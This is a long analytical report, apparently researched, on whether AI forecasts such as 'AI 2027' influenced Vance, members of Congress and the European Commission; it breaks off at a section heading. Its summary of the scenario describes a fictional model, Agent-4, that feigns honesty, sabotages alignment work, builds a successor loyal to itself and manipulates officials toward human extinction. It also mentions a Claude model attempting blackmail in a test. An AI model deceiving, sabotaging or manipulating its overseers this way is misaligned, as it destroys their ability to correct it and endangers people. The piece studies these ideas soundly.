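Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat's previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Vance named neither him nor the paper, but it was almost certainly "AI 2027", the scenario Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published on 3 April. Even so, the remark is stronger evidence that a senior official read "AI 2027" than any known evidence that one read Aschenbrenner's essay.

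### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the draft to make it more engaging.

The AI 2027 team started from the present, wrote what they thought would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the story and started again, many times. They first wrote the ending in which the United States races ahead. They added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* describe this ending as harder to write. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more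 than 100 people.

This method produces a coherent story, but a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely to happen in full. If each of ten steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. An official can therefore find every page plausible and still doubt that events will follow the scenario.

### From automated research to superintelligence

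The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, hoping to outpace its American competitors and DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure each model's contribution with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as its staff would make in three months without AI.

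| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Well-defined coding tasks, under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Research engineering almost as good as the best people's | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Coding better than any person's | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI research better than any person's | 50 |

Coding comes first partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because other parts of the research slow it down. "AI 2027" attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and half to more compute, so it estimates that the overall pace roughly doubles.

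OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build practice tasks that teach Agent-3 "research taste", meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. This had been the human staff's main advantage. By September the multiplier is 50, and a year of algorithmic progress takes about a week. Aschenbrenner, who also thought that a shortage of chips for experiments would limit automated researchers, had estimated a factor of about ten. "AI 2027" describes its estimates as highly uncertain. Someone who expects experiments to be a tighter bottleneck could accept the forecast of automated programmers in March 2027 and still not expect superintelligence that year.

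The danger in the story comes from poor alignment, meaning that a model's goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain's researchers cannot write goals into a model directly, so they reward good behaviour. Because their tests catch only some lies, Agent-4 learns to appear honest without being so. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. When the human researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they circulate a memo inside the company.

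### The theft and the president's choices

In the "AI 2027" scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain shows its Agent-2 model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute in February 2027. The officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

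In "AI 2027", a staffer gives the president a memo with options that run from doing nothing new to nationalising OpenBrain. Technology executives tell him that nationalisation would destroy the source of the gains, so he only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

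Even with the stolen model, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace because it has too few chips. By August, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. The White House tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Beijing asks about an arms control treaty, without success.

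Some of these details also appear in earlier texts. OpenBrain's Pentagon contract has a DX rating, and the US-China commission had wanted the same priority for AI suppliers in November 2024. Aschenbrenner had predicted both Chinese theft and a government project. An official who repeated one of these ideas after April 2025 could have found it in any of the three texts.

### Race and slowdown

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives The New York Times a memo about Agent-4. In response, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee votes 6–4 to continue or 6–4 to slow down.

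In the race ending, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. China's leader, who now has good reason to fear both the Americans and his own AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The new model becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and persuades the generals to build new weapons. It then arranges a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AI that replaces both of them kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

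In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds models that reason in plain English so that people can check the models' plans. America's pause is short, and to protect the country's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain. The United States and China discuss a deal in December 2027, but neither trusts the technology for checking on the other, and they do nothing. Two months later, the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose." OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028.

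When introducing a podcast with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox described the two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". A reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought only extinction was realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the scenario but criticized the slowdown ending for needing several "wildly optimistic miracles".

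The vice president also appears in the slowdown ending. In March 2028 the vice president, whose gender "AI 2027" does not specify, is running in the presidential primaries and takes credit for having stopped OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence.

### The forecast and its dates

"AI 2027" states that it is not a recommendation, and the *Footnotes* add that its authors hope none of it happens. They knew that some people present advice as prediction to help it come true, and denied doing so. Kokotajlo told Douthat the same thing. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, reported that he saw even the slowdown ending as a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Some critics still read the scenario as advocacy, because one ending is plainly better than the other and in that ending the White House takes control. An official could easily draw the same lesson.

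The "AI 2027" authors wrote in November 2025 that 2027 had been only the most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians had ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Kokotajlo's own date has moved back and forth:

- In May 2025 he told Douthat that 2028 now looked more likely than 2027.
- By September 2025 his median was 2029. One reason was an experiment by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants while believing that they were working faster. He concluded that people at the AI companies were probably overestimating how much the tools helped them.
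- In November 2026 Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, the researcher debating him, put the chance at about 20%.

His co-author Larsen had a median of 2030 for superintelligence that summer. After a year of apparent retreat, the lead author has returned to the date in his title, which is no longer an unusual forecast. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Officials who had never heard of "AI 2027" could now read its date in their trade press.

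### What Vance said

Rodriguez put the scenario's readership at more than a million in its first few weeks, and by August 2026 Rodriguez and Cox were writing of "millions". Online readership figures often count visits, and many visitors to a 50-page scenario probably stopped early. The figures are good evidence of circulation, the first level of influence, but they don't show whether the scenario reached officials, for which the main source is Vance's interview.

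Douthat released his conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, on 15 May 2025 (Douthat, 2025). Discussing the arms race between the United States and China, Kokotajlo argued that if both countries had superintelligence but only China used it fully, China would completely dominate the United States in technology after a year or so. He expected any president who heard that argument to be sympathetic to cutting red tape.

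Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome a few days later, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass, and released the episode on 21 May. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked whether AI would transform the economy during the administration, and mentioned that his last guest had predicted imminent doom. Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He said people had once expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but there were now more tellers than before, doing slightly different work. Douthat pointed out that this assumed slow change by the standards of current predictions, and Vance agreed.

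Vance was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about the military and criminal uses of AI. He could imagine waking up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe. He said he was worried about "this stuff", then added that he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the podcast.

The remark is good evidence for level two, that an official read the text, because Vance volunteered that he had read it without Douthat asking. But he did not say how much he had read or cite any of its claims. His comments about jobs are hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI does a quarter of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027, so he had evidently not adopted its forecast.

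The remark also raised the scenario's standing. The newsletter Faster, Please! said one reason to think about a new Claude model in terms of "AI 2027" was that Vance had read the scenario.

### The question about a pause

Douthat then asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that the Catholic Church was, and that he hoped the new pope would do so.

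People who follow AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. Some think it shows that "AI 2027" failed. The vice president had read a story in which racing China leads to human extinction, yet when asked about stopping, he cited the race with China as a reason not to. Some go further and argue that the scenario made things worse by presenting a pause and the Chinese threat together, since officials forced to choose will always choose to stay ahead of China.

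The scenario failed in this sense only if it was meant to win officials over to a pause and Vance's answer amounted to a refusal. The harsher version also requires that he worried less about China before he read the scenario, but the evidence is against that. In February 2025, two months before publication, he gave a speech at an AI summit in Paris. Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, listed the speech's main themes as avoiding overregulation, keeping America in the lead, and resisting authoritarian governments that might impose their values through AI. The United States then stayed out of the summit's joint declaration, which China signed (Fortune, 2025). Douthat had also raised the "arms race component" himself in his question, so Vance did not need the scenario to think of it.

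Others call the answer a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. The vice president said he didn't know whether the country would pause and named a practical obstacle, when he could easily have said that it would never pause while China was racing. In their view, the scenario had made him take seriously the possibility of losing control of AI.

This reading holds only if Vance meant what he said and was readier to dismiss a pause before he read the scenario. There is no earlier answer to compare with this one, because the Paris speech was about regulation and leadership. "I don't know" is also a safe reply to a hypothetical question about a disaster. Even if he was sincere, his openness could have come from his faith or from the worries about cyberattacks he had just described.

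Vance's answer also differs from the scenario on which country would refuse to pause. He feared that China would, but in "AI 2027" China wants a slowdown in both endings, because it is behind or expects to fall behind, and the United States turns it down. A reader who accepted this account of the two governments would have been at least as worried about Washington as about Beijing. Vance may have read that part and disagreed, or he may not have read that far.

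At most, we can say that Vance's objection was conditional. He asked what China would do, so proof that China had stopped would have answered the one objection he gave. He did not say that AI was too valuable to pause or that talk of losing control was nonsense, which would have been closer to David Sacks's view that August.

### Vance's statements after the interview

In July 2025 Vance appeared at "Winning the AI Race", a Washington event that promoted the administration's AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) reported that the hosts on stage included Sacks and Jacob Helberg, who had been the main public advocate of the US-China commission's AGI project. In August, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025), Vance again doubted the most pessimistic predictions about employment.

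In another interview, Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that America was probably 12 months, or perhaps two years, ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. If China caught up, he said in the remarks, which The Blaze published, America might never have an edge in AI again. Kokotajlo, Amodei and Aschenbrenner had all argued something similar, but Vance did not give their reason, that AI speeds up AI research.

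Vance sounded more anxious in 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos. On a call with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and other company heads, he was alarmed that such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and told them that "we all need to work together on this." This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, also available from Sarkariforms as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

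In 2026, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), a profile published in *The Atlantic* that June, found it unclear how his views might lead to policy. A Stanford law professor told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effect on jobs.

By early September 2026, Vance was talking about AI in religious terms. He told a Christian podcaster that he felt "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired model. He called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

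Little of this suggests that "AI 2027" influenced Vance. In these remarks, he mentioned none of the scenario's distinctive ideas, which are automated AI research, models that deceive their developers and the theft of model weights. He had already expressed discomfort with chatbots and doubts about job losses in the May 2025 interview, and he cannot have got his expectation of little unemployment from the scenario.

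If "AI 2027" influenced Vance, the influence is most likely to appear in his comments on cybersecurity. In the scenario, a model first gets the administration's attention through its skill at hacking, and Vance was worried about the end of cybersecurity almost a year before the alarm over Mythos. But he had already read the scenario when he said so, so it is impossible to tell from his statement whether the worry came from it. A similar statement from before April 2025 would rule out the scenario as the original source. The scenario isn't needed to explain his alarm in 2026, because by then the models could do what he feared.

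### The sequel, "AI 2040"

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", which openly gives advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander called the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

Kokotajlo explained the method to Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer and Lawfare editor, in August. He thinks many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone thinks through in detail what would happen if a government tried them. "AI 2040" is his team's attempt to test its own plan this way. It assumes that the government follows the plan, and that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. He ranked loss of control first among the dangers the team hopes to avoid, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorism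 with biological weapons.

In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race China through the period when AI improves itself or to make a deal. Under the proposed plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would then work toward superintelligence slowly, while able to see one another's progress. AI companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

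Vance asked in 2025 whether China would stop too, and under the plan in "AI 2040" American inspectors would be able to see for themselves. The plan would work only if China could not hide a large project, and in "AI 2027" both governments doubt that the technology could guarantee this. The plan also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice, because the companies would disclose the algorithmic secrets that he most wanted to keep from China. An official who had accepted his argument for locking down the labs would have to give up most of it to support "AI 2040".

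Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He was more hopeful by August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reacted favourably to the July petition by AI company employees. He also told Frazier that he might have put the events of "AI 2040" in the wrong order. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal, which is the order that China hawks demand. He now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, because the public already wants that and China would be more likely to join a system that already worked.

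## Which forecasts members of Congress and witnesses cited in hearings

Official transcripts of congressional hearings record which forecasts members and witnesses cited. On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on China held a 100-minute hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". It took place five weeks after the release of a podcast interview in which Vance mentioned "AI 2027" in passing. Nobody at the hearing named "AI 2027", "Situational Awareness" or any essay by Amodei or Altman, but one witness said three times that AI of the kind those texts describe could arrive around the end of 2026.

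### Who said what on 25 June 2025

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists 16 members as present, 14 of whom spoke. The three witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

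The table counts each person once for each subject they raised aloud and leaves out written statements. A speaker counts under loss of control if they described AI acting against the people running it or escaping their control.

| Subject | Members (of 14) | Witnesses (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A "race" with China over AI | 9 | 2 (Beall, Clark) |
| AGI or superintelligence, by name | 4 (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Torres, Tokuda) | 1 (Beall) |
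| The year such AI might arrive | 0 | 1 (Clark) |
| Loss of control | 4 (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran, Tokuda) | 2 (Beall, Clark) |
| AI that does AI research | 1 (Moran) | 2 (Beall, Clark, both in reply to Moran) |
| The Manhattan Project | 2 (Torres, Nunn) | 1 (Clark, in reply to Torres) |
| "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027", or an essay by Amodei or Altman | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the nine members who talked about a race never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. For most of them, the race was about chips, electricity, stolen technology and who would sell AI to the rest of the world.

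Members cited other sources. Seth Moulton quoted his own Boston Globe op-ed, Ritchie Torres used a Politico analysis of clean-energy projects, and Ro Khanna mentioned the work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Jill Tokuda named Amodei, but only for his idea of taxing AI companies' revenue. Members cited these sources but not the essays, which suggests that they weren't thinking about the essays. The evidence is weak, because each member had only five minutes.

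Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, was the first to mention AGI. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which, he said, the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He said, without giving evidence, that China was making an all-out push to dominate it. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The only source he cited on AGI was a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing it. Beall's prepared statement also mentioned bunkers, probably because he had seen the same news story.

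### How members used Clark's date

Clark (2025) said in his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He described it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", putting Amodei's phrase in quotation marks but not attributing it. Later in the hearing, Beall used the phrase too and credited "my friend Jack". Members heard Amodei's idea that morning because his company had sent Clark, its head of policy, to tell them about it, so the hearing is not evidence that any of them had come across Amodei's essay.

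Clark's answers to four members came back to timing:

- Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Clark said that extremely powerful systems would arrive in "18 months or so" and that there had to be a federal solution.
- Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted states to keep their power to regulate. Clark told him "single-digit years", and said the state option should stay open if Congress passed nothing.
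- Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether AI companies should help pay for the power grids they rely on. Clark said Congress would need to be ready to discuss wider changes to society in three or four years.
- Khanna, a California Democrat, asked when the government needed standard safety tests. Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026.

None of the members asked Clark how he had arrived at his date or how confident he was. The answers differed, so an aide could have recorded the forecast as 18 months, a few years, or less than ten years. Clark also told Khanna that it was too early to decide whether outside testing should be mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with his own timetable.

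Moulton made the most use of the forecast, saying he hoped Clark's answer would inform his colleagues' votes on the moratorium that week. But he had argued for leaving room for the states before he called on Clark, so the date supported a position he already held. Congress rejected the moratorium, and nothing in the transcript connects that result with Clark's forecast.

Clark's most concrete request tied to the date was for electricity. He said the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027. Torres was already objecting to the repeal of clean-energy tax credits, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had met with several energy companies that morning. Both could agree that America needed more power without deciding whether AGI was close.

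Clark's written statement also included evidence about automated AI research, which no member brought up. Anthropic had tested how much several models could speed up the training of another model. The updated version of China's DeepSeek R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4, the best American model on the test, reached 200%, and an experienced human engineer reached 400%.

Clark used the date again in September, in reply to written questions from members. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked which loopholes in the chip export controls were most urgent. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) objected to sales of Nvidia's H20, which the administration had let resume in July. Although Stevens hadn't asked when powerful AI would arrive, Clark warned that the sales would help China during "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". Amodei had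 made the same argument in January.

### Beall, Mahnken and the Manhattan Project

Beall told the committee that America was in two races with China, an ordinary contest for economic and military advantage and a race to superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He gave no date, but said that people were talking about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI could arrive before anyone was prepared, and that superintelligence might come within "the next several years".

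In his written statement, Beall (2025) said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States might need a treaty with China, but he said neither aloud. In his spoken testimony, he still suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing, but accompanied it with promises that America would outcompete China. He also asked for a classified programme to test models for loss of control. Someone who read only the transcript would underestimate how far he disagreed with the idea of winning.

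Tokuda had evidently read Beall's written testimony. She told him it "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether that would endanger everyone even if America kept control of its own. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers. Clark's September document doesn't include an answer.

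*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Tokuda's sentence without its opening words, "Mr. Beall, your testimony makes clear that". Without them, her summary of Beall's view reads as her own. She may well agree with him, since she treated the danger as serious in her question, but the shortened quotation overstates what she said.

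Torres, a New York Democrat, came closest to the US-China commission's recommendation. He said that America should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He did not mention the commission or Aschenbrenner. When he asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was a false analogy, Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had created the technology and were still building it. But Clark agreed that the chips and energy should be in the United States, and that the most powerful systems would eventually need the full protection of the country's security services.

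Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, then said the panel had highlighted that AI was "the Manhattan Project of our generation". But Torres had raised the comparison, and Clark, the only witness to discuss it, had doubts. Fox Business quoted Nunn's line in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, so it reached many more people than Clark's doubts did.

Moran asked the question closest to the essays' argument. He said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked how America could use this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Anthropic had seen Claude try blackmail in an artificial test. Beall said that a system able to build its successors was the "very clear red line", and Moran agreed.

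Moran's question does not establish that he had read "Situational Awareness" or "AI 2027", although automated research is central to both. He gave no source, and AI companies were by then openly discussing the idea. He could have learned about it from an aide, a briefing or a newspaper.

Unlike the others, Mahnken (2025) said in his written statement that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop or when people would adopt it. He expected a long competition in which America could fail by slowing down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its innovations. He supported export controls but thought China would get better at making its own technology.

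If Clark's timetable was right, chips sold to China in 2025 might determine who has powerful AI in 2027. Mahnken gave the committee reasons to restrict chips that did not depend on a deadline. He was less worried that AI would make Chinese commanders unbeatable than that they would believe it had and start a war over Taiwan that they could not win. An official who agreed with Mahnken could support most of what Clark asked for without accepting the 2027 date.

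### Older forecasts in September 2025

Nancy Mace of South Carolina, chairwoman of the House Oversight Committee's technology subcommittee, opened a hearing on 17 September 2025 by saying that some experts thought AGI or "the singularity" was a few years away and others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. According to the committee's transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she then asked Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, about Elon Musk's forecast that the singularity could come as early as 2026.

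Hammond explained that "singularity" can mean the point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the point at which AI builds its own successors. He thought 2026 was "a pretty aggressive expectation", but expected AI to cross something like that threshold this decade. Mace said people in the industry had told her 1,000 or 2,000 days, which would be mid-2028 or early 2031. Hammond preferred 2029, a date he got as a boy from a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by that year. Hammond said current trends suggested Kurzweil had been right.

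Hammond also gave the subcommittee a calculation its members could check, which Clark had not done in June. He cited more recent evidence from METR, which found that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do tasks that take human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would bring that to just over nine hours, a full working day, within 8 to 14 months.

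Hammond also cited Clark's testimony that transformative AI could arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Someone searching congressional transcripts for that date would find two witnesses, though Hammond was repeating Clark. Clark had not mentioned that Amodei's essays gave much the same date, so Hammond's audience was two steps removed from the essays.

A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said in a question to Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026. That date was Musk's, and Hammond had just called it aggressive. McGuire moved straight on to the other witnesses, and Hammond never corrected him. Quoting only McGuire's question would therefore misattribute the 2026 forecast to Hammond.

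Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence, leaving out the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Aschenbrenner opened his chapter on superintelligence with the same passage, so Burlison could have found it there, but people have quoted it in books and articles about AI ever since Good wrote it.

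Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, was the only other one to mention AGI. She said she was "far more skeptical" of AGI and of threats to human existence in the foreseeable future, and she wanted Congress to deal with fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Shontel Brown, asked her about bias and worker training but not about AGI.

Three of the six members present talked about AGI, superintelligence or the singularity, a larger share than in June. They got their ideas from Musk, unnamed people in the technology industry and a mathematician writing in the 1960s. In 2025, members could easily find a short timeline without reading Aschenbrenner, Amodei or Kokotajlo.

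The exchange most likely to affect a law was about chip sales to China. Hammond told Mace that the least Congress could do was pass Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act. She asked whether the House had its own version, and he said he didn't think so. He had argued earlier that export controls would stop China from overtaking America within a few years. That argument relied on China's faster growth in electricity supply, not on Kurzweil being right.

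### A witness names "Situational Awareness"

At the select committee's hearing of 16 April 2026 on Chinese theft of AI technology, a witness finally cited the essay by name. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wrote in his statement, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), that "shrewd analysts" had seen the current threats coming far in advance. His example was "Situational Awareness", which had predicted "the central importance of security" and identified China as an adversary in AI. Mahmood called Aschenbrenner only "a former OpenAI employee" in the text and named him in a footnote.

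Mahmood used the essay as evidence that good forecasting is possible. He wanted Congress to fund small expert government offices that could do more of it, including $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. His argument did not rely on the essay's date for AGI. By then Aschenbrenner's warnings about security had become easy to cite, because in January a jury had convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit.

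Some of Mahmood's recommendations resemble Aschenbrenner's more closely than his citation suggests. He wanted the National Security Agency to lead simulated attacks on AI labs, which Aschenbrenner had also asked for. He also proposed that the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers, including those without military contracts. But he credited neither idea to the essay, and other security specialists had suggested similar measures.

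Mahmood rejected the idea of a government AGI project. He cited the US-China commission's recommendation as one of several discussions of a "hypothetical nationalization", then wrote that American AI does best under private competition. He thought China might try such a project by bringing its scattered chips and researchers together under state control. He also cited Gladstone's "America's Superintelligence Project" twice, once for insiders' belief that foreign states regularly steal model weights and once for a joke at one lab that the lab was really the leading Chinese AI company.

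He was a witness, though, so his footnotes don't show what the committee's members had read. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, gave no forecast for AGI in *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*. He recalled the June 2025 hearing, said it had made the stakes very clear, and warned that with the wrong policies America might have fewer technologies worth stealing "ten years from now". He would have little reason to worry about that if he expected AI to surpass people at everything soon, so he had probably not adopted Clark's timetable.

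### What a citation in a hearing can show

Committees choose their witnesses and usually know roughly what they will say. Beall had set out the same three-part plan a few weeks before he testified, in a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall 2025). In it he said America potentially had only three years to act, and he was willing to consider nationalising AI companies if necessary. A committee that invited him could expect to hear about superintelligence, so his testimony is better evidence that somebody on the committee wanted the subject raised than that its members had just learned of it.

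He left the three years and the nationalisation out of his statement to Congress. In his January 2026 testimony, which FDD published, Matt Pottinger also left out the date that he and Amodei had given in their op-ed. Witnesses want to persuade members of Congress, and may leave out a forecast they believe if they expect it to sound strange. Counting citations can therefore understate a forecast's influence as well as overstate it.

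Staff prepare much of what members say. Krishnamoorthi came to the June hearing with posters and video clips, and told Clark that "my staff" had typed the question about eating disorders shown on one of them. Witnesses also prepare their remarks in advance. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), published at 6:14 that morning, three hours before the hearing began, described what Clark would tell lawmakers. Unplanned remarks, such as McGuire's mistake about Hammond, are often the most revealing.

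The June transcript also shows how members had been learning about AI. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, greeted Clark, an Anthropic executive, with "good to see you again" and asked about an experiment he had seen in Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi mentioned something Clark had told members in an earlier meeting. These hearings contain no evidence as strong as Dunn's question that any member had read the famous essays. Meetings with people like Clark may also have shaped views that are credited to "Situational Awareness" or "AI 2027," but they leave much less of a public record.

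A floor speech would be somewhat better evidence of a member's own choice of source, since no witness prompts it. But staff also draft many floor speeches, and members can insert remarks into the Congressional Record that they never delivered. The hearings don't show whether any member has named the texts in a floor speech.

Members' concerns can also change without any citation. In September 2025 Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked mostly about jobs, Chinese bots and chips made in Taiwan. At a later gathering of lawmakers, described in a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Min, he asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall was one of the experts there, so Crane could have got the worry from him. But the same report described a new AI model so good at hacking that its developer was restricting who could use it, which could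 also have prompted the question.

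## The European Commission president's 2025 forecast and its sources

In a speech about the EU's budget on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said officials had once thought that AI would "only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She did not say where the new date came from. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked for the evidence under the EU's freedom-of-information law, which covers the Commission. The Commission answered with the names of three company heads and a professor. Members of Congress who mention a date at a hearing can usually avoid such requests, because America's freedom-of-information law does not cover Congress.

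### A line she had used before

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. Von der Leyen complained that 90% of the roughly €1.2 trillion budget for 2021–2027 had no flexibility once the negotiations ended, and she wanted more freedom to move money in the next one. Her examples of changes that nobody could plan for so far ahead included AI, storms, floods and heatwaves. She also called it "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her point was that forecasts go out of date quickly, and that the new one could too.

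Von der Leyen did not define "approach human reasoning." Her forecast was weaker than Amodei's, which was that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and a reader could reasonably apply the phrase to a model that did well on hard mathematics problems. This made her forecast hard to disprove, and people could easily restate it as a stronger claim.

Three months earlier she had been more cautious. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February, she said that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time". Both speeches gave about the same date and used the same slightly odd phrase. Whoever drafted the budget speech probably took the line from the Paris one and changed "some expect" to "we expect". That change made the Commission responsible for a forecast it had previously only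 reported. If the line did come from Paris, the people who influenced it are those she called "some" in February.

### The Commission's reply

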